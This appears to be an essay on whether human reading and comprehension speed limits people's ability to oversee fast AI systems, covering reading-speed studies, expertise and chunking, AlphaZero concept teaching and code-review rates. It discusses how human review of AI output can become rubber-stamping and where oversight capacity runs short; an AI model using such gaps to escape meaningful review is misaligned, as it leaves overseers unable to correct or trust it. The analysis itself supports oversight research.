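# Human comprehension speed as a limit on overseeing fast AI systems

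## Reading, understanding and checking: the terms and the argument

Human review of AI output is a person's examination of something an AI system has finished, before anyone accepts, merges, publishes or acts on it. Lawyers, mathematicians and programmers developed their habits of reviewing drafts, proofs and code when the author was another person, who wrote more slowly than a colleague could read. AI systems write much faster than people do, so it matters whether the speed of human comprehension limits how much AI work people can responsibly approve, and how strict that limit is.

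In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried about the delay. A machine that works faster than its operators think may finish the job before they grasp what it was doing, and their criticism then comes too late to be useful. He compared the operator to a driver who sees a wall but brakes only after hitting it. The argument requires only that the machine be faster than people, not cleverer.

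### Four acts under one word

"A human reviewed it" can mean at least four things, and most of the confusion about AI oversight comes from sliding between them.

Reading means taking in the text. A proofreader at a physics journal can read every line of an article on quantum fields, correct the commas, and catch a misnumbered equation without understanding what the article claims.

Understanding, or comprehension, is having a mental model of the output good enough to predict what it does and to answer questions its text does not answer. Someone can repeat a report after only reading it, but must understand it to say what would happen in a case it leaves out. A person can also understand an output without checking it. For example, a new member of a hospital's finance committee might understand a draft budget well enough to say how a fall in admissions would affect it, but never compare the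 total with what the hospital is allowed to spend.

Checking is deciding whether an output meets a stated standard. It can take far less than understanding. Someone told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how anyone found the two numbers. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn takes 22 failed attempts before 83 works. A check settles only the standard it addresses, so the multiplication doesn't show whether 83 and 97 are prime. Checking can also take more than understanding: an engineer may know exactly how a program works and still have to run it to learn whether it is fast enough.

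Oversight is review combined with the power to stop, change or reject what the system does, and the grounds for doing so. A tester who finds a fault just before a release has checked the system, but she has not overseen it if only her manager can delay the release. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI in office work, distinguishes a verification bottleneck, where people lack the time and mental effort to evaluate documents, from a ratification bottleneck, which concerns who has the authority to approve them. Wiener described the reverse of the tester's case, power without grounds, using a patient with locomotor ataxia who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, a manager may have a stop button but no way of knowing when to press it.

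Software developers sometimes submit or approve code that they have not fully understood or checked. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at one large multinational company and a survey of 2,590 more. Among those who could compare, 49% said that they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify their own change, while 26% said less often. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after the code had been merged. Others described colleagues who "rubber stamp" changes, approving them without doing the rest of the review. All of this is self-report from a single company, so it shows that such cases exist but is weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

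### An overnight run

Suppose an engineer at an online shop leaves a coding agent to rewrite the code that calculates refunds overnight. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. By morning, the agent has produced a pull request with 3,000 changed lines and a 6,000-word report on what it did.

A pull request is a set of code changes that an author submits for review before it is merged into the shared codebase. One or more colleagues inspect the changes and comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the changes, reject them or ask for another round. Review is meant to find defects, but Newman and colleagues also list spreading knowledge around the team and sharing ownership of the code as purposes. One of their interviewees called review his main way of understanding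 what was happening in the product.

The engineer can stop at any of the four acts. She can read the report and scroll through the lines. She can understand the change, which means she could say what the new code does with an order paid half by card and half by gift voucher, even though that case isn't in the report. She can check that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, perhaps by running tests, without understanding how the code calculates the refund. And she can oversee, which means rejecting the pull request for a reason she can state and having the rejection stand.

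The report helps her, but the same agent wrote it, so somebody still has to check that its account of the code is true.

Two quantities describe her position. Review rate is the amount of output a person examines per hour at a stated thoroughness, measured, for example, in lines of code or documents. The thoroughness must be stated because she can skim much faster than she can read closely enough to answer the voucher question. Review capacity is the review rate multiplied by the reviewer hours available. If she is the only reviewer, running a second agent overnight doubles the lines waiting for her but doesn't change her review capacity.

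### The argument in four premises

The pessimistic case about overseeing fast systems runs as follows.

1. AI systems produce consequential output faster than the responsible people have hours to examine it.
2. Oversight requires that some person understand the output before anyone approves it.
3. The pace of understanding depends mainly on the person.
4. No tool or channel raises that pace enough. (A channel is the route by which information reaches a person, such as a page, a screen, a voice or a brain implant.)

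If all four hold, people must either hold the system to human pace or approve what they have not understood.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are claims about quantities, so measurements could in principle settle them. Premise 2, that oversight needs understanding, is a claim about what oversight is. Someone can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion by denying premise 2.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a modern economic version of the argument, using two cost curves. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between the curves is a growing range of work that agents can do but people cannot afford to verify, so "human verification bandwidth" becomes the scarce resource. The paper states premises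 1 and 3 clearly but is weak evidence for them, because the widening gap follows largely from assuming that biology limits how far verification costs can fall and that nothing comparable limits automation costs. Catalini and colleagues also do not go as far as premise 4. They think that better tools for observing agents, and practice on simulated work, could let verification keep up.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a formal model of labour demand, puts the shortage into one line. Let G be the number of items waiting for a check, V the stock of human capacity, κ the capacity that one item uses up, and m the share of checking that machines can do at any scale. When people cannot keep up,

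checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG).

If machines check a share m = 0.2 of the output and people have the capacity to check half of the rest, the total checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If output doubles and nothing else changes, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total drops to 0.4. As output keeps growing, the total falls towards 0.2, the share that machines check. The formula covers only capacity, not the error rate among unchecked items or which items people will choose to look at.

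There are four possible remedies. Hiring reviewers raises V. Helping each reviewer understand faster lowers κ, though premise 4 amounts to the claim that κ will not fall far enough. Producing less lowers G, which is the "human pace" half of the conclusion. Raising m is different because a machine check removes the need for human understanding rather than speeding it up, and whether that still counts as oversight depends on premise 2.

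One reply to premise 1 is that better systems need less review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, gives a numerical example against this. If AI-assisted development triples the applications that reach a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Total harm falls only if accuracy improves faster than volume grows. That can happen, so the example shows only that better accuracy per item does not guarantee less total harm.

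Another reply is to let AI review AI. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a person remains accountable for the result, so someone must verify the machine reviewer; giving that job to another machine only repeats the problem, and the chain still ends with a human whose capacity is as limited as before. The paper seems right that a human must do the final check, but less convincing about how much work that check takes. Multiplying 83 by 97, for example, takes far less work than the search that found those factors. It is still unclear how much code or mathematics can be checked with so little work. Proof assistants, programs that mechanically check proofs written in a formal language, are the most developed attempt to make this possible. Catalini and colleagues also object that AI systems which share blind spots will miss the same faults and leave everyone more confident than they should be.

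### What must a person understand?

The meaning of premise 2 depends heavily on what "the output" covers. On a strong reading, someone must understand each thing the system produces. On a weaker reading, they need only understand what the system does well, where it fails, and when to step in.

European law uses the weaker reading. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The high-risk rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

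The article does not require anyone to understand every output. The original proposal was more demanding, but it also concerned understanding the system rather than each output. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes a draft under which overseers would "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The refund agent probably falls outside the duty. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, and rewriting a shop's refund code fits none of these.

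This does not refute the strong reading, because a law can require too little. The best reason to hold that reading is that a check covers only the standard somebody thought to write down. For example, a test that no refund exceeds the payment will pass code that sends the right amount to the wrong customer. An engineer who understood the change might notice the error. The broken mail view that Newman and colleagues report was a fault of this kind, because seeing the damage required knowledge of the product beyond the problem being fixed.

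One objection to premise 2 is that people often approve things they do not understand. A hospital manager signs for drugs whose chemistry she could not explain, but premise 2 requires only that *some* person understand, and in the hospital a pharmacist does. Compilers are a better counterexample, because programmers do not read the machine code they produce. However, compilers have behaved predictably for a very large number of users, and an agent's new rewrite of the refund code has no such record.

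The words "some person" also matter because code no longer always has a human author who understands it. When a colleague wrote the 3,000 lines, at least one person had usually understood them before the review, so a hasty review only deprived the team of a second opinion. But if an agent wrote them overnight, the reviewer may be the first person to understand them, or nobody may understand them at all.

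### Slowing down or signing blind

Some organizations already follow each half of the conclusion. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, the volunteer project behind a Linux operating system, that require human review of every pull request. They also cite the software company StrongDM, which forbids human review of code in its instructions to its agents.

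A rule that requires review does not guarantee understanding. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker with limited time and attention, who can do a task by hand, delegate it and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. Even without laziness or dishonesty in the model, workers who are poor at spotting errors may stop verifying when time and attention are short, and some who would rather avoid AI delegate because they can no longer fit in the work by hand. Catalini and colleagues reach a similar result for firms, which find it profitable to deploy unverified output because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. One developer told Newman and colleagues that "people are in a rush" and want "an approval, they don't want a review". A company can therefore adopt the Debian rule and still end up with something close to StrongDM's practice.

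The conclusion may also be too absolute, because understanding comes in degrees. In the same survey, 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The engineer at the online shop could do the same by learning how the new refund code fits together, checking that the design is sound, and leaving most of the 3,000 lines to tests. She would then have a fair chance of catching a design fault, but she would approve code with a wrong comparison sign if no test covered that case.

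## How fast people read

The engineer has to read the refund agent's text before she can understand or check its work. Psychologists have been timing readers since the 1890s, so the minimum time this reading takes is fairly well known.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies of 18,573 adults and estimated the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. The average for reading aloud was 183, based on 77 studies of 5,965 people. The silent readers were healthy native speakers, mostly university students, so 238 may be a little high for everyone else. In one study, students read 248 words a minute and people from the wider community read 218.

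The fiction rate, 260 words a minute with a usual range of 200 to 320, rests on much less. Brysbaert could find no study of people reading novels purely for pleasure, so he asked 48 volunteers to time themselves on the next book they read. He explains the gap between fiction and non-fiction mainly by word length, and offers a correction for English:

expected rate = 238 × 4.6 / average word length in letters.

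Fiction averages 4.2 letters a word, which gives a reading speed of 261 words per minute. His own article averages 5.1, which gives 215, and a technical report would probably be close to that.

Reading speed varies widely between people. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch-speaking adults on paragraphs of about 150 words. The slowest read at 129 words a minute and the fastest at 878, but half read at between 204 and 276. The top figure may be unreliable because participants reported for themselves when they had finished.

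Many textbooks give 300 words a minute as the normal reading rate. One source of that number is a table a researcher published in 1978, in which ten skilled readers averaged 308. Brysbaert noticed that these readers closely match ten undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the same researcher had tested three years earlier.

### What the eyes do

When people read, their eyes stop for about a fifth to a quarter of a second, then jump to a new place. The stops are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. Some jumps, called regressions, go back to words the reader has already passed. A reader sees only seven or eight letters clearly during each fixation. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in which a reader who makes four fixations a second and sees seven letters in each takes in 1,680 letters a minute. An average word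 takes up six letters, including its space, so a reader can take in about 280 words a minute.

That is close enough to the measured rates to suggest that the eyes limit reading speed. If so, people should be able to read much faster on a display that doesn't require them to move their eyes.

Rapid serial visual presentation flashes words one at a time in the same place, so the reader can keep looking at one spot. *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate* (Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues, 2016) reports six experiments that used it with Italian adults, with six to ten people in each group. In the basic version, four words appeared with no gap between them, and the participant then said aloud as many as possible, in any order and with no time limit. A program adjusted how long each word appeared, based on the answers, until it found the duration at which the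 person got 80% of the words right. Dividing 60,000 by that duration in milliseconds gives the reading speed in words a minute, so someone who needs 100 milliseconds a word reads 600 words a minute.

When they isolated decoding, the recognition of written words, the rate approached 1,200 words a minute. The first and last words in the sequence raised that figure a lot. Each flashed word partly obscures the ones before and after it, an effect called masking, and the first and last words have a neighbour on only one side. People could name the first word at 1,365 words a minute and the last at 1,787, but the second at only 696 and the third at 496. In continuous text, most words would have neighbours on both sides, as the second and third words did.

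The other experiments changed one condition at a time, with these results in words a minute:

| What changed | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| A row of # symbols before and after four unrelated words | No symbols: 604 | Symbols: 420 |
| Where four unrelated words appeared | All in one place: 585 | Spread across the screen: 316 |
| Number of words to hold in memory, in ordinary text | Six: 896 | Twelve: 524 |
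| Word order, with twelve words | Original order: 524 | Scrambled: 369 |

The second row shows how much eye movements slow reading, and from it Primativo and colleagues conclude that they limit reading to about 300 words a minute. They concede that the gaps between their words were wider than in print, which may have exaggerated the slowdown. The third row conflicts with the paper's abstract, which gives a rate of 800 words a minute once there are more words than short-term memory can hold. None of the twelve-word conditions came near 800, and the paper's discussion puts the memory limit at roughly 250 to 500 words a minute.

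Reading speed varies so much between people that all these averages also depend heavily on who takes part, especially an average of only six people. Marinelli, Horne and colleagues (2014), in *Does the mean adequately represent reading performance?*, gave a similar test to 22 English students and found rates from about 90 to over 1,100 words a minute.

### Naming words and following a text

Primativo and colleagues had their participants name words and did not test comprehension. The engineer needs more than that, even from a first reading of the report.

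In studies that tested comprehension, the results depended on the length of the text. In a 1992 experiment that Brysbaert describes, Gary Rubin and Kathleen Turano showed people paragraphs of 95 to 125 words and raised the speed for as long as they could answer three out of four questions. The median was 790 words a minute for paragraphs laid out normally. With flashed words, six of the nine participants reached 1,652 words a minute, the equipment's maximum. But a paragraph lasts only about four seconds at that speed, and Brysbaert compares this to a sprint. In a 2015 study, people read a chapter of an Orwell novel as flashed words for more than 20 minutes and could pause the stream when it went too fast. They averaged 200 words a minute, about the same as people who read from a book, but did worse on the comprehension test.

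So those readers gained nothing on continuous text when their eyes had less to do. One explanation is that language processing limits speed more tightly than the eyes do, whether people read or listen. Recorded speech stays intelligible to healthy young listeners when it is sped up to about 260 words a minute, which is close to the silent reading rate. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study that compared the two directly, concludes that people's reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are very similar. Brysbaert and Vantieghem found that people with larger vocabularies tended to read faster (a correlation of 0.34), while the speed at which people could recite numbers and months was unrelated to their silent reading rate. Brysbaert suggests that reading and listening may both be limited by the time the mind needs to build and store the meaning.

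This supports premise 3, that the pace of understanding depends mainly on the person, and weakens the simplest objection to premise 4, that a better display would let people keep up. The text matters too. In one experiment, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. A brain implant would change how people receive information more radically than a better display would, and the later section on implants covers estimates of the speed of thought in bits per second.

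### Speed reading

Speed-reading courses promise to train people to read faster. Evelyn Wood's Reading Dynamics programme began in 1959, and phone apps that flash words on the screen have revived the idea. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues reviewed the research in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed, say from 250 words a minute to between 500 and 750, and still understand the text as well. They think skimming is reasonable for someone who can accept moderate comprehension. They recommend reading practice and a larger vocabulary for people who want to read faster without understanding less.

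The most successful speed readers are good skimmers who already know the subject, according to *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review. Without that knowledge, they often remember little and cannot answer substantive questions about the text. The engineer at the online shop knows how refunds work, so she could skim the agent's report and pick up its outline. But she doesn't know what the agent changed overnight, and skimming is least reliable for learning that.

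Some older studies suggest that many people can read somewhat faster than they do and that a few are naturally very quick. Guy Buswell, who photographed readers' eye movements, argued in 1959 that college students could be pushed 100 to 300 words a minute above their usual rate with no drop in tested comprehension. Two experiments in the 1970s found that paying people made them read faster with little loss of comprehension. Another found six students who read at more than 450 words a minute and understood a text as well as six who read at 200 to 300, though the test had only ten questions on 4,286 words. None of these results shows that a course can turn an average reader into a very quick one.

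Apps that flash words also prevent regressions, the backward eye movements readers make to reread earlier words. Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues (2014), in *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, blocked readers from rereading and found that comprehension fell. Primativo and colleagues cite the inability to reread as one possible reason why people understand flashed text less well. The other possible reason is that readers lose the early, blurred look at the next word that they get in ordinary print.

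### Reading in order to know

The psychologist Ronald Carver described five reading speeds, which he compared to the gears of a car: memorising a text at 138 words a minute, learning it at 200, ordinary reading at 300, skimming for ideas at 450 and scanning for a particular word at 650. Brysbaert found good evidence for only one of these distinctions, between reading and scanning. When people scan, their eyes make longer jumps and shorter stops, and they seem to recognise the shapes of words without working out what they mean. Skimming may be a mixture of scanning and ordinary reading, in which people read the parts that look interesting and miss what is in the rest.

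People slow down to roughly 100 words a minute, and often less, when they expect to have to recall a text. In a 2019 study, participants read texts at 189 words a minute but studied matched texts at 54. Brysbaert attributes the extra time to rereading and connecting the parts, rather than to reading each word more slowly.

An eye-tracking study from 2002 by Jukka Hyönä and colleagues fits that account. They asked people to read a text and then summarize it in writing. Readers who went straight through at 231 words a minute scored 77%, while those who went straight through at 133 scored 66%. The highest-scoring group, at 83%, took about as long as the slow group but spent the time going back to headings and to the places where a topic began or ended. Reading slowly did not by itself improve scores, so a rule that reviewers must spend a minimum time on each page would not guarantee that they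 understood it.

### The overnight run, read once

At 238 words a minute, a person would need about 25 minutes to read the agent's 6,000-word report. The 3,000 changed lines would take another 2 hours 6 minutes, assuming 10 words a line (30,000 words), for a total of just over two and a half hours. A reader at 300 words a minute would need two hours for everything, and one at 175 would need nearly three and a half. If the lines average five words, the code takes half as long to read.

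These times assume that the engineer reads every word once and that code can be read as fast as prose. The studies behind the 238 figure deliberately left out proofreading and studying for facts, the tasks that most resemble review. To answer the voucher question, she would have to follow an amount from one file to another and back, with many regressions. Studying the report alone at 100 words a minute would take her an hour instead of 25 minutes. At the prose rate, she would read about 1,430 lines of code an hour, which can be compared with the measured review rates in the later section on code.

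The laboratory figures also apply only to readers who stay on task. In one study, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter while a researcher watched and 69 minutes at home, by their own records. Their quiz scores did not differ. In another study, people reading difficult passages reported that their thoughts had wandered during 42% of the sentences sampled. People also take longer to read English when it is their second language. Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read half a novel 17% more slowly in English than in Dutch.

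Even so, the engineer could read one night's output by lunchtime. Reading the output of five such runs would take her more than twelve and a half hours, not including the time needed to check the refunds.

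## How expertise speeds understanding

Two engineers can read the refund agent's report at the same 238 words a minute and understand very different amounts of it. The one who has worked on the shop's payment code for years will usually understand more, because much of the knowledge a reader needs isn't in the text.

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished three levels at which readers mentally represent a text (summarized by Graesser and Zwaan). The surface code is the exact wording, which readers mostly keep only for the clause they have just read. The textbase is the meaning of what the text states, with the few inferences that connect its sentences. The situation model represents the people, objects and events the text describes. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) note that many researchers equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model.

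Suppose the agent reports that refunds now go back to each payment method in proportion to what the customer paid with it. A reader who has only the textbase can repeat that rule, but a reader with a situation model can also work out that if a customer paid £60 by card and £40 by gift voucher and returns a £50 item, £30 goes to the card and £20 to the voucher. If she also knows that the shop's vouchers expire after a year, she will see that the £20 may go to a voucher the customer can no longer use. The report doesn't mention expiry, so she can find this problem only by combining the text with what she already knew.

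### Chunks

While the engineer builds her model, she has to keep its parts in working memory. George Miller estimated in 1956 that working memory holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four. But each item can be a chunk, which is a familiar pattern that a person has stored in long-term memory and can handle as one unit. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 are eight items to someone who sees no pattern in them and two to someone who sees the years 1945 and 2001. If everyone can hold roughly the same number of chunks, experts can hold more information only by having bigger chunks.

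Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973) tested how well a master, a strong amateur and a beginner could remember chess positions. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

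The master was not simply remembering famous games. In a further test on nine positions from a puzzle book, he recalled the four he recognized hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%).

Chase and Simon found where each chunk ended by timing the pauses as players put pieces down. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares or form a row of pawns. After a longer pause, the next piece was much less likely to be related to the last. A master who remembers 20 pieces but has room for only about five chunks must be fitting four or five pieces into each.

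Chunks save time as well as space. Chase and Simon cite an estimate, from research on tasks such as mental arithmetic, that a person needs about 2 seconds to start on a chunk and 0.3 seconds for each further element in it. At those rates, going through 20 elements as five chunks of four takes

5 × 2 + 15 × 0.3 = 14.5 seconds,

while going through them one by one takes 40. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that expertise can nearly triple a person's pace on familiar material, which is the kind of gain that speed-reading courses promise.

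Recalling where the chess pieces stand differs from understanding the position, but earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot links the two. He found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do. Good moves occur to masters early, while weaker players spend a long time analysing bad ones. Chase and Simon proposed that the patterns a master recognizes bring the good moves to mind.

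### What it takes to become a master

Chase and Simon's study had only three players, and its result on random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that showed random positions for up to ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand. The only exception was Chase and Simon's study.

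Masters have only a small advantage in recalling random boards. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a player 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Gobet and Simon found that each additional 400 points went with recalling about one more piece on random positions, compared with about five on real ones. They rejected the idea that masters guess more, because masters put down slightly fewer wrong pieces than weaker players. They think that a random board sometimes contains a familiar pattern by chance, and that masters notice it more often because they know more patterns. In their computer simulation, recall of random positions rose with the number of chunks the program had learned from real games.

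A chess master is usually estimated to have stored about 50,000 chunks. Simon and Chase also estimated that reaching a high level takes 10,000 hours of intense practice and study, or about ten years. That works out to five new chunks an hour. A company that needs more expert reviewers next year therefore can't train them from scratch.

Later research also changed the theory. In another paper, *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon concede that parts of the original model were wrong. Masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and a distracting task disturbs their memory much less than it would if they held everything in a small short-term store. Experts seem able to put familiar material into long-term memory quickly, so their advantage may be even larger than the five-chunk calculation suggests, though it still depends mostly on the material being familiar.

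### Conventions in code

Programmers have chunks too. *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) proposed that expert programmers rely on plans, which are standard fragments of code for common jobs, and on rules of programming discourse, which are conventions about how to put plans together.

A program might contain the lines "Count := Count + 1" and "Sum := Sum + Num". Both add to a variable, but a programmer recognizes the first as a counter and the second as a running total, and expects each variable to behave that way in the rest of the program.

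Soloway and Ehrlich compared programs that followed the conventions with programs that broke them. Experienced programmers had trouble understanding the unconventional programs and lost most of their advantage over novices. In one respect, this result is more relevant to review than the chess experiments, because a reviewer still has to understand unconventional code that works, whereas a random chess position contains little for a master to understand.

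Suppose the refund agent names a variable "refund_total" but uses it to store the number of refunds. The program may still run correctly, but an experienced engineer will probably assume that the variable holds an amount of money, read the next 50 lines on that assumption, and have to start again when something contradicts it. If nothing obviously contradicts it, she may never notice the mistake.

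Expertise speeds review only where the output uses patterns the expert already knows. Premise 3, that the pace of understanding depends mainly on the person, therefore needs qualifying, because the pace depends on how well the person's knowledge fits the output. Hiring an expert helps, but so does making the agent follow the team's conventions, because a senior engineer can then understand a standard ten-line routine at a glance. But she may recognize the routine without reading it and miss the one line the agent changed.

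### Learning a machine's patterns

A coding agent that learned from human programmers will often write in a human style. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, is a harder test of whether expertise speeds understanding, because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It became stronger than any human, and nothing in its training pushed it towards the patterns that masters know.

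In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation that the program preferred and compared it with worse ones. At every step they recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it evaluates a position. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those of a worse line, they looked for a list of weights v such that

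v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A v that meets this condition represents something that is present at every point in the good line at least as much as in the bad one. The researchers favoured solutions in which most weights were zero, so that each v would capture a single idea. They also ran the search with the inequality reversed, to find things that choosing the good line avoids.

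To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checked whether it improved on examples it had not seen. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

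Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
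| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to push a pawn to drive it away, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This apparently wasteful detour weakened the pawn shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. A player who relied on familiar principles had good reason to choose the ordinary move and no obvious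 reason to look further.

The results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The four players, who each studied different concepts, solved a combined 11 more puzzles after the teaching than before. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching, so the gain may have come from practice or an easier second set. Schut and colleagues add that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. They call the study a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need a larger one.

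Even if the whole gain came from learning, some of the world's best players still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying carefully selected examples. An engineer reviewing an overnight pull request has no such examples. The grandmasters also learned without anyone naming or explaining the concepts, and the researchers acknowledge that their descriptions may not fully capture those concepts. A person who learns this way might be able to predict what a system will do without being able to say why, but an overseer who rejects an output needs to be able to give a reason.

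People can recognise some of what such a program has learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Neither study tested how well people follow the networks' moves, so they are only indirect evidence about review. They suggest that a reviewer may find much of a strong system's work familiar and still miss the part that makes it strong. The later section on refereeing covers AI-written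 proofs that mathematicians find hard to read.

### Feeling sure

A reviewer who recognizes most of what she sees will probably feel that she understands it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how reliable that feeling is. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips, write a detailed explanation of how each one worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were consistently lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

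Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge how well they know facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than how well they can explain how things work. The engineer may therefore be right that she remembers which files the agent changed and how to run its tests, but wrong that she could explain why the new code splits refunds properly, and that explanation is often what matters most in a review.

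Experts may be better at judging their understanding in their own field, but a study of how well people understand zips can't show how much better. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand things, though it infers this from Keil's experiments on ordinary people. The evidence is strong enough to treat a reviewer's feeling of having understood as only weak support for an approval, but not to say how often that feeling misleads professionals.

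Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their understanding when they had to write an explanation. Before she approves the pull request, the engineer can similarly write down what the new code will do with the half-card, half-voucher order, and why, and then run it. If the result surprises her, she needs to read more of the code.

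## The time it takes to review code

The engineer would get through about 1,430 of the agent's lines an hour at the average reading speed for prose. Programmers who review code carefully go much more slowly.

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how teams at IBM inspected programs. A team usually consisted of a moderator who ran the process, the program's designer, its coder, and a tester. Each of them studied the material alone before the team met. At the meeting one member, usually the coder, explained the program in his own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. The others asked questions until somebody recognized an error. The moderator wrote it down and the team moved on, because the meeting was only for finding errors. Afterwards the coder made the corrections and the moderator confirmed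 that he had dealt with every item.

For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan suggests planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. An inspector has to do both, so the overall pace is

1 / (1/125 + 1/150) ≈ 68 lines an hour.

Reviewers get through business programs faster. At the insurance company Aetna, a team of three to five people prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539, or about 306 an hour for both steps combined. The program had 4,439 statements, and the inspections of its design and code found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of its first six months in use. That is a very good result at more than four times the pace, but it comes from a single program.

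The refund code is more like Aetna's program than like an operating system, so 300 lines an hour is a reasonable review rate. At that rate, the 3,000 changed lines take ten hours to review, compared with just over two hours to read once.

### Faster reviews find less

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, recommend a slower pace. They analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work. Review pace affected the share of defects the developers found, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or fewer, developers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

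So a careful review at the recommended pace may still miss close to half of the defects. The developers also had an advantage over the engineer, because they had written the programs and knew what each part was supposed to do. Even so, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, concludes that self-review improves quality without raising the total cost, provided it comes before testing.

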